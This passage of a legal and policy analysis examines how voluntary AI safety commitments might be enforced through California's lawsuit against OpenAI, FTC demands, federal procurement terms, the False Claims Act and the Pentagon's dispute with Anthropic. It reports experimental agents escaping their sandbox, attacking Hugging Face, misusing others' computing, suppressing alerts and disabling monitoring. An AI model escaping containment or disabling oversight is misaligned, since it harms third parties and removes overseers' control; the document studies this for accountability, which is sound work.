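An FTC demand can also result in no public case. In July 2023 the agency sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about, among other things, false statements its models made about real people, and it brought no public case in the next two years. The public may learn more this time if either company asks the FTC to narrow its demand, because the agency normally publishes such petitions.

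### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

California's suit relies mainly on the July attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that there were 700 agents and that no human was directing them. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

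California is using the attack to show that OpenAI had misdescribed its own precautions, not to recover Hugging Face's losses. The attack alone doesn't prove this, because precautions can fail even when a company has described them truthfully. The state therefore needs evidence of what OpenAI was doing, and what it knew, before the agents got out.

OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases, but California alleges that it deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting with models. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources. According to the state, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI may not dispute this last point, since the state attributes it to OpenAI's own account.

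"Ignored" and "missed" would have different legal consequences. If staff saw the signs and carried on, any later assurance about strict oversight looks knowingly false. If nobody noticed them, the assurance may still have been misleading, but the case would be about poor monitoring rather than concealment. The state can still try to prove either.

The complaint also alleges that the attack was far from unique. It says OpenAI recently admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number helps the state argue that the public still needs protecting, which a single incident would not establish. However, the state says it doesn't have the details of all these incidents. It accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

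That may be partly why the complaint pleads its facts "based on information and belief". Lawyers use the phrase for claims they have reason to believe but can't yet prove first-hand. Once the case is under way, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalize a company that refuses.

### The unfair competition law

The first of the suit's two legal bases is California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. Despite its name, it mostly protects consumers. It bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, along with misleading advertising, and the state can win by proving any one of these.

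A "fraudulent" practice under section 17200 is much easier to prove than fraud in the ordinary legal sense. The state has to show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anybody relied on a statement and lost money. The test is close to the FTC's test for deception.

A practice is "unlawful" under Section 17200 if it breaks some other law. A breach of a data-security statute, for example, can also be unfair competition, which adds Section 17200's remedies to the statute's own. "Unfair" is the least settled of the three terms. In consumer cases, some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, others ask whether it offends a policy found in a specific law, and others apply a test modeled on the FTC's. These tests might give different results for OpenAI's decision to run capable models without their usual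 safeguards, because the company could argue that researchers have to study a model in that state to learn how dangerous it is.

The attorney general has an advantage over private plaintiffs, who since 2004 have been able to sue under section 17200 only if they lost money or property because of the practice. That requirement could be an obstacle for the nonprofits that have brought similar cases. In late September, one sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Four others, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Those five companies are all of the accord's signatories except Nvidia.

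The nonprofits may be able to get past this obstacle. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can sue if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it complains of. The attorney general doesn't need to show any such loss.

### Public nuisance

The second basis is public nuisance, which does not depend on what OpenAI said. California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Typical examples are a polluting factory or a blocked road. Section 3494, which the state cites, allows public officials to have a nuisance "abated", meaning removed or made safe.

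California Attorney General Bonta argues in the complaint that OpenAI's testing endangers people who never chose to deal with the company. He describes a continuing threat to any computer or network connected to the internet, and argues that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from it.

California courts have sometimes applied nuisance law broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was hazardous. But in 2021 a trial judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers, finding that the local governments had not proved the companies' marketing led to improper prescriptions.

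The case against OpenAI is easier to make than either of these in that OpenAI was itself running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, while paint and pills pass through many hands before they hurt anyone. But lead paint was still on the walls of the homes, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days and most people in California probably never noticed it. That makes the case harder, because California has to persuade the court that an ongoing risk of further attacks is already a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public, or close enough to one to justify an order.

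### What California says OpenAI got wrong

The California Attorney General says the disputed statements come from OpenAI's assurances to users and the public. The table lists the main statements alongside the conduct that the state contrasts with them.

| What OpenAI told users and the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It conducts experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
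| It tests models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) secure enough to keep them from breaking out and doing damage | The environment was flawed and exploitable, hundreds of agents got out of it, and OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times |
| It monitors its models robustly | It learned of the attack from the victim, days later |
| It applies appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It omits or removes safeguards during training and experiments, failed to follow its own internal policies, and pressed on despite evidence that its precautions were inadequate |

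All four statements describe what OpenAI does rather than promise what it will do, so the state can compare each one with what OpenAI was doing at the time.

Some of these claims are easier to disprove than others. "Constant oversight" is fairly concrete. If logs show that nobody was watching the agents for two days, the claim was wrong for at least those two days. A judge would find it harder to decide when monitoring stops being "robust", or which safeguards are "appropriate" for a model that no customer can use. The sandbox claim falls in between. Hundreds of escaped agents are good evidence that the sandbox was too weak, but OpenAI could say that it reasonably believed otherwise. An honest mistake is not a complete defense under section 17200, because the state doesn't have to prove intent.

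The dates of OpenAI's statements and discoveries will also matter. According to Boone, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A discovery in October can't by itself show that an earlier statement was false when OpenAI made it. The discovery is more useful against statements that the company left on its website afterwards, and as support for a court order about future testing.

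### Which promises the suit relies on

California bases its deception claim on what OpenAI told the public and its customers. In the paragraph summarizing the claim, the state also accuses the company of failing to follow its "own internal policies", but it doesn't name any commitment to a government. It doesn't need to, because a misleading statement on a company's website can violate section 17200 even if the company made no promise at the White House.

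OpenAI signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, which could still be useful as evidence. But the attack came from experimental models during internal testing, and a promise to red-team models, for example, doesn't obviously cover the safety of the testing itself. The 2026 accord would fit the facts better because it covers training as well as deployment, but OpenAI signed it two months after the attack, so the attack can't have breached it.

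OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, seems a more natural fit. Customers can read it, so a failure to follow it could make a public statement misleading. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". A company with loosely written rules can make the same argument in court, although a judge may have limited sympathy for a company that benefits from its own vague wording.

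The two legal bases cited in the complaint's caption do not include California's frontier AI statute, which bars misleading statements about compliance. The state could still rely on that statute through the "unlawful" part of section 17200, since violating the statute would be an unlawful business practice.

Bonta also has a legally binding promise from OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, it signed an agreement with the attorney general's office that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. One of them requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. A claim for breach of that agreement would be simpler because the state would not have to show that OpenAI had misled anybody. The agreement exists only because OpenAI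 needed the state's approval to restructure. The White House had no comparable bargaining power in September 2026, or at least did not use any.

### What California wants from the court

The state wants to change how OpenAI works through an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties and, according to Boone, any profits from the allegedly risky practices.

Unlike the FTC in most cases, California can seek penalties for a first violation. If the state wins, courts have little choice about imposing them. The California Attorney General's complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*, describes them as mandatory for each act of unfair competition. The judge decides how large they are.

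A 2023 statute made the demand for profits possible by letting the attorney general also ask a court to make a company give up its gains. Before then, California courts had limited what plaintiffs could recover under section 17200 mainly to money that a defendant had taken from identifiable victims. The state would still have to show which gains came from the unlawful practice. OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT and from businesses that use its models, not from an experimental model that nobody could buy. The state might argue that the company saved money by spending less on security, or that it got its next model to market sooner.

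The injunction could matter more than either. A judge could order OpenAI to stop making misleading claims about its testing, but the company could comply by rewriting a web page. An abatement order would probably have to go further, because changing the claims wouldn't make a test environment safer. It might require stricter isolation, continuous monitoring or outside inspection. OpenAI would then have a legal duty to take roughly the kind of safety measures the accord describes, and a judge could hold it in contempt if it didn't.

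### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and openly since the attack to understand and address misaligned behavior, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The company said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

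A company usually can't defend itself against a consumer-protection suit by showing that others have the same problem, and a state can sue one company at a time. But the comparison with other companies could help OpenAI on the nuisance claim, where the court asks whether its conduct was unreasonable. If the best-known labs all tested models in much the same way, OpenAI could argue that it met its industry's standard, though the state would answer that an entire industry can be careless.

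OpenAI could also argue that its public warnings kept anyone from being misled, and that a customer who had read about agents that cheat and deceive would hardly believe that OpenAI had them fully under control. The state itself alleges that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But the state uses those warnings to argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". A general warning about what AI might do also doesn't cancel a specific assurance that the company's own tests are secure.

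OpenAI might also raise a free speech defense, arguing that its posts about safety research contribute to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Nike in 2002. Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities, and the activist Marc Kasky sued under section 17200, claiming that the statements were false. The court held 4–3 that the statements could be commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers.

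*Kasky v. Nike* is probably the most useful precedent for the state. Nike's statements were about how it did business, not the quality of its shoes, and much the same is true of OpenAI's statements about its test environments. But no court decided whether Nike's claims were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without ruling on the main question, and Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million. OpenAI could ask today's justices, who have generally protected corporate speech, to rule on that question.

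OpenAI will probably also argue that nothing is left to fix. In August it said it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring, according to Lecher. A court normally needs a reason to expect future violations before it issues an injunction. The state will point to the later incidents and the reports that agents disabled monitoring. It may have more trouble using the August improvements as an admission that the old safeguards were poor. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove culpable conduct, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The state might still be able to use the changes to show that better safeguards were feasible.

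### What a win would establish

If the FTC brought a deception case and won, it would establish that a developer's statements about how it tests and controls its models can be material to consumers. Courts have not tested that idea for frontier AI. A settlement would bind only the company that signed it, although other developers' lawyers would read it. So far, the FTC's subpoenas show only that the agency is willing to request information.

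A California win under the "fraudulent" part of section 17200 would show that a company may be liable for giving the public a false picture of its safety practices, which is narrower than a rule that companies must keep their safety promises. If OpenAI had published nothing about sandboxes or monitoring, the state would have had no misleading statement to sue over, even after the same attack. The judgment might not apply to a developer that promised the President it would hire an external auditor and then didn't, as long as it never told the public that it had hired one.

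The nuisance claim could apply to that developer, but only if its conduct endangered the public. The duty would come from the danger, so it would apply equally to a company that had never signed a commitment. For people who mainly want safer testing, this might be better than enforcing a promise, but it would be almost irrelevant to whether voluntary commitments bind anyone.

Neither action had produced a ruling by early December 2026. The first ruling in the California case will probably be on a demurrer, a motion in which OpenAI would argue that the suit fails even if everything in the complaint is true. If the judge rejects the demurrer, the state can start collecting the logs and emails it says OpenAI has withheld. A judge would try the section 17200 claim without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury in such cases, even when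 the state seeks penalties.

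## The case for using government contracts

A company that never mentions its AI commitments in public faces little risk under consumer-protection law. But if it sells to the government, an agency can refuse to buy until the company signs a statement about its safety practices. The agency can also write a voluntary promise into the contract. This adds three things the 2026 accord lacks: payment in return for the promise, wording as exact as the agency wants, and remedies under contract law for a breach. The agency can seek those remedies without showing that consumers cared about the promise.

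President Jimmy Carter used federal contracts in a very similar way in 1978. To slow inflation, his administration had asked companies to keep wage and price increases within voluntary limits. An executive order then required companies with federal contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they were complying. Labor unions sued, arguing that this made the limits compulsory. The full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the program in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), reasoning in part that nobody has a right to a government contract.

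### From the tender to debarment

Suppose a federal agency wants its AI supplier to have an external auditor check the supplier's safety controls. The agency has a tool for each stage of the purchase.

1. **Requirement in the tender.** The agency lists the audit in the document that invites companies to bid. It can reject any bidder without an auditor, or just score such bidders lower.
2. **Certification.** The bidder signs a statement to the government that it meets the requirement. If the statement is false, the company risks much more than losing the contract.
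3. **Contract clause.** The clause makes the audit a continuing duty and settles what the accord leaves open, such as which controls the auditor examines and how often. A supplier that dismisses its auditor after winning the contract is then in breach.
4. **Audit right.** The agency reserves the right to read the auditor's report, inspect the supplier's records or test the model itself. Otherwise it knows only what the supplier tells it.
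5. **Withheld payment or termination.** The agency can hold back money for work that doesn't meet the contract, or terminate for default, usually after giving the supplier a chance to fix the problem. The supplier may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement, and other agencies will see the termination when they consider its next bid.
6. **Suspension and debarment.** Debarment excludes a company from new contracts throughout the executive branch, usually for no more than three years. Suspension is a temporary exclusion during an investigation. The grounds include fraud, willful failure to perform a contract, and other conduct serious enough to cast doubt on whether the government can trust the company.

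Debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish, so a company that has fixed its problems can often avoid it. This makes the threat useful for getting companies to change. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts over its conduct in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It lifted the suspension in March 2014, after BP agreed to five years of oversight of its ethics, governance and safety, including reviews by an independent auditor. The six signatories of the accord have promised something similar, but BP had a much stronger reason to keep its promise.

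### Triple damages for a false certification

The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union army. It applies to a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement material to such a claim. The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim.

"Knowingly" covers reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge, so an executive who signs a certification without asking whether the audit took place risks liability. A supplier that promised in good faith to complete an audit by March and lost its audit firm in February has probably breached the contract, but it hasn't made a false claim unless it then certifies that the audit happened.

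Suppose an agency pays $1 million a month for an AI model, and the supplier has certified that an external auditor examined its safety controls. After a year and 12 invoices, the agency learns that no auditor had examined them. The amount the supplier owes depends mostly on how much less the model was worth without the audit.

| | Unaudited model worth 10% less | Unaudited model worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
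| Government's loss | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| Loss tripled | $3.6 million | $36 million |
| Penalties for 12 invoices | About $170,000 to $340,000 | About $170,000 to $340,000 |
| Total | About $3.8 million to $3.9 million | About $36.2 million to $36.3 million |

The lower figure seems more realistic, since the agency used the model for a year and presumably got some value from it. The government can recover the whole price only if it proves that what it received was worthless. A jury found that the contractor SAIC had falsely certified it had no conflicts of interest while advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in 2010 the appeals court in Washington threw out the damages award because the trial judge had told jurors to ignore any value in the advice.

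The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 25 percent if the government takes over the case and up to 30 percent if it doesn't. In the 10 percent example, an employee who reported the missing audit could receive between about $570,000 and $1.2 million. This provision might be the Act's biggest advantage for AI safety, because employees are often the only people outside management who know that a company has skipped a test.

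A false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. Without that limit, a supplier could owe triple damages over a trivial lapse in paperwork. The Supreme Court called the standard "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about unlicensed staff at a Massachusetts clinic. Under the ruling, an agency can't make a term material just by labeling it a condition of payment, although the label helps. If the agency keeps paying when it knows about a violation, that is strong evidence that the term wasn't material.

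This could easily defeat an AI case. If newspapers report in January that a supplier has no auditor, and the agency keeps paying its invoices through June, the supplier's lawyers will have a good defense. An agency that wants to preserve its claim has to be willing to withhold payment.

Cybersecurity cases show how the Act can work when a contract contains a technical safety standard. The defense contractor MORSECORP told the Pentagon that it had scored 104 out of 110 on the required security controls. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142. MORSECORP didn't correct its report for almost a year, and by then the government had subpoenaed it. The company paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025. The Pentagon had written the standard in detail, so the two scores could be compared directly. Nobody has yet written a similar scale for an AI company's safety controls.

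### What agencies require of AI suppliers

Federal agencies already put conditions on the AI they buy, mostly about data and political bias. On 3 April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI procurement, according to Department of Energy guidance (2026). M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and calls for testing and human oversight in high-impact uses. M-25-22 covers how they buy it, including who owns the data and how to avoid dependence on one vendor. Both rely on agencies' own risk management rather than the commitments developers made in 2023 or at the Seoul summit.

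A third memorandum, M-26-04, gets closer to the mechanism that supporters of contract enforcement want. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to require that any large language model they buy be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", meaning that it answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. Agencies had to add these terms to new contracts immediately and, where practicable, to existing contracts before extending them. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

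Vought also told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". This wording is meant to let an agency terminate a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, but it would also help in a False Claims Act case. OMB could add a sentence or two applying the same wording to an external audit.

M-26-04 overlaps with one voluntary safety commitment, though it does not mention any. Agencies must ask vendors for a model card or similar document describing the model's training, risks and test results, and the 2023 signatories promised to publish much the same information. An agency may also ask about red-teaming, but only as a check for biased output. A footnote allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, if they announce the criteria in advance. So an agency could give credit for good safety testing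 without new instructions from the White House.

The newest rule is an AI clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use. It took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model's use at any time. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. After a termination for cause, the clause caps what the contractor owes toward decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order.

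The law firm Wiley writes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and show that it has complied, partly through signed statements from its subcontractors. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a developer can't use its standard customer agreement to avoid it.

Neither Will nor Wiley lists a voluntary safety commitment among the clause's terms. The closest term is the seven-day rule, which a contractor would break if it loosened its safeguards without reporting the change on time, even if it had never promised anyone to keep them. If the contractor did report the change on time, it would comply with the rule, and the government would then have to decide whether to stop using the model.

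Some procurement specialists think the GSA's AI acquisitions clause is a big improvement on earlier versions. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left officials a little room to pressure vendors for political ends.

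A contract can also weaken safeguards. GSA published its first draft clause in March 2026, in the aftermath of what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That draft would have barred models from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies and given the government a license to use the system for any lawful purpose. GSA dropped both terms in a June revision, which *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes as a response to the first draft. Under the revision, contractors would also get written notice and time to fix a violation before a termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

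### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic split over restrictions in the terms of use that Anthropic insisted on keeping. The Pentagon did not accuse the company of breaking a safety promise, but the dispute is still the best recent evidence of how much power the government has over an AI supplier.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes. The company had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets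 out what followed, drawing on the court's opinion:

- On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Anthropic learned of this by email the next day.
- On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

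The exclusion went beyond canceling a contract and also stopped other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Much of the reasoning came from Emil Michael, the undersecretary who now helps lead the task force overseeing the accord. He argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and might make the software stop working if it disapproved of an operation.

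The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under the narrower statute, section 3252 of the military procurement code. The judge found that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, holding that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

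The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that a supply chain risk exists if somebody may manipulate a product in a way that denies its function, whatever the motive. It also accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear the company's side later. The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but they found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive acts like sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions.

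On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

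Although Anthropic won one case and lost the other, the two rulings have the same implications for an agency that wants to enforce a safety promise. The agency faces fairly little legal risk if it excludes a company for rejecting a term that the agency considers essential, but much more if the company can show that it was really being punished for its public criticism. An agency would therefore be safer putting an audit requirement in the contract first and acting only on a documented breach. It also wouldn't need a supply-chain designation. The 2018 law is poorly suited to a case about a missing auditor, and the agency could decline to renew the contract instead.

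The ruling might make safety promises harder to enforce in one respect. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Outsiders would then hear less about what a contractor had agreed to and whether the government had asked it to remove a safeguard.

### Promises made in return for consent

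Governments also have leverage when a company needs official permission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so it could not easily restructure its business in 2025 over the objections of the California and Delaware attorneys general. Both used this leverage to get safety commitments.

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025 is the closest thing so far to a legally enforceable version of the accord. Under its main safety terms:

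- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees the development and deployment of models. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the new for-profit company.
- The for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.
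- OpenAI gives the state advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and at least 21 days' notice of changes such as a sale of control or a new mission.
- Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

A signatory can leave the accord by announcing its withdrawal, but OpenAI can end this memorandum only with California's written consent. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, although a judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply.

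Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar terms after a review of more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes them as a condition of the state's decision not to object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

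These terms mostly cover who has power inside OpenAI, and much less how OpenAI must use it. The committee can stop a dangerous release, but OpenAI doesn't breach the agreement if the committee reviews the evidence and allows the release. OpenAI also never promised California that its test environments were secure, so to enforce the agreement over the July attack on Hugging Face, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI had kept the committee from doing its job or had given inaccurate information during the review. A separate promise to keep taking steps to reduce risks "to teens and others" is too vague to be of much use in court.

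Critics were divided over the result. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported "important, unanswered questions" about the safeguards. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, counted 20 concessions to the two states in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group still thought the new structure went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the original plan.

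Few AI companies will need this kind of permission, since most did not start as charities, but other approvals could serve the same purpose. When T-Mobile merged with Sprint, it signed a security agreement with the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, and in 2024 the committee disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for violating the agreement. A government could ask for safety terms when an AI developer seeks approval for a merger, a foreign investor or a data center on federal land. But the government loses most of its bargaining power once it gives approval, so it has to anticipate all the terms it will need.

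### How much federal business is worth

Losing a federal contract would cost a leading AI company very little directly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Its Pentagon contract had a ceiling of $200 million, the same as those the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025. That equals about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue, and the government could spend less than that. Spread evenly over the contract's two years, the full amount would come to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

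Civilian agencies have paid even less. Until the end of October 2026, they could get Claude for $1 per user, and Google was offering its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Selling $1 Claude licenses for two million government employees would have earned Anthropic only as much as its other business did in about 16 minutes. At these prices, withholding payment is pointless and triple damages are nearly pointless. Triple damages on a 47-cent contract would be $1.41. The penalty for a single false invoice would be larger, at least 10,000 times the price of the product.

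Recent pricing changes should make contracts a better enforcement tool. Under Anthropic's new agreement with GSA, agencies pay for what they use at a 40 percent discount, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI made a similar change in September. An agency that relies heavily on a model could soon be paying millions of dollars for it, so it would be able to withhold more money and recover more for a false certification. Without a minimum purchase, it can also stop buying as soon as it loses confidence in a supplier.

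The government also has leverage beyond the revenue it provides. Companies that sell their best models for a dollar evidently want federal customers for other reasons, such as prestige and the hope of larger contracts later. A debarment might also alarm banks and hospitals that care about a supplier's reputation. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude affected every defense contractor that used it, so Anthropic probably stood to lose much more than its own contract.

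But Anthropic kept its two restrictions and challenged the Pentagon in court. The rest of the government did not follow the Pentagon's lead either. GSA announced its expanded agreement with Anthropic on 27 October, a month after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. An agency that cuts off a supplier over a missing audit can't count on other agencies to do the same unless the government debars the company. An agency that has built its work around a model may also be reluctant to give it up.

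### Companies and conduct outside the contract

Contracts bind only companies that want to sell to the government. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments, such as Zhipu in China, are unlikely to seek American federal business. An agency that downloads a model under a free, open-source license has no payment to withhold, and M-26-04 does not require agencies to apply its terms to such models. Developers that supply agencies may also not be parties to the contract. Vought notes that agencies commonly get models through resellers and other intermediaries, so how much agencies learn can depend on whether the developer cooperates. GSA's clause partly addresses this by extending its duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

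These gaps matter less for the 2026 accord than for the Seoul commitments, because four of the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) have sold AI to the Pentagon. A company that wanted to avoid an audit requirement would have to give up that business to a competitor that accepted the requirement.

The law also limits which conditions an agency may set. Federal agencies can restrict competition only as far as their needs require, and a company that thinks a tender is too restrictive can protest to the Government Accountability Office. Presidents have somewhat more freedom under a 1949 statute that lets them set procurement policy to promote economy and efficiency. Carter's wage and price limits met that standard because they could plausibly save the government money. Three federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden's order that contractors' employees be vaccinated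 against COVID-19, largely because they saw too weak a link between the statute and a public health measure. A fourth upheld the order but vacated its decision after Biden withdrew it.

The Trump administration has also set conditions on how contractors run their businesses. A GSA notice describes a March 2026 executive order under which agencies should not do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity programs. This condition is no more related to product quality than a requirement for AI safety audits would be, and arguably less. However, the diversity order has the advantage of resting on existing discrimination law, while no federal law requires an AI company to have an auditor.

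European rules are stricter on this point. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, contract conditions must relate to what the authority is buying, and its preamble excludes conditions about a company's general corporate policy. European public buyers can use model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, that cover risk management, documentation and audits. These clauses are based on the EU's AI Act, concern the particular system the authority is buying, and do not refer to the developer's voluntary commitments.

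Each part of the accord would need its own justification. An agency can easily justify an outside check on controls that stop a model from hacking other systems, because the model will run on the agency's network. It would have more trouble justifying a check on biosecurity controls if it only wants the model to draft letters. Requiring an independent board committee would be even harder to justify, because that concerns how the company governs itself.

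Unreleased models are the hardest case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that no agency had bought, so a contract for ChatGPT would not normally cover them. An agency could argue that a supplier unable to contain its experiments puts customers' data at risk, and ask for evidence that the supplier's test environments are secure. The argument would be much stronger if the supplier stored government data on systems the experimental models could reach.

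## The case for relying on audits and public reporting

A government can publish what it knows about any AI developer, and about models that no agency has bought, so publicity reaches some of the companies and experiments that government contracts don't cover. Supporters expect a bad result to penalize a company through embarrassment and possibly lost business.

### The argument for self-policing

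The White House is the most important supporter of this view. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump told reporters after the signing that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Basu (2026) calls the accord "deliberately light-touch" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

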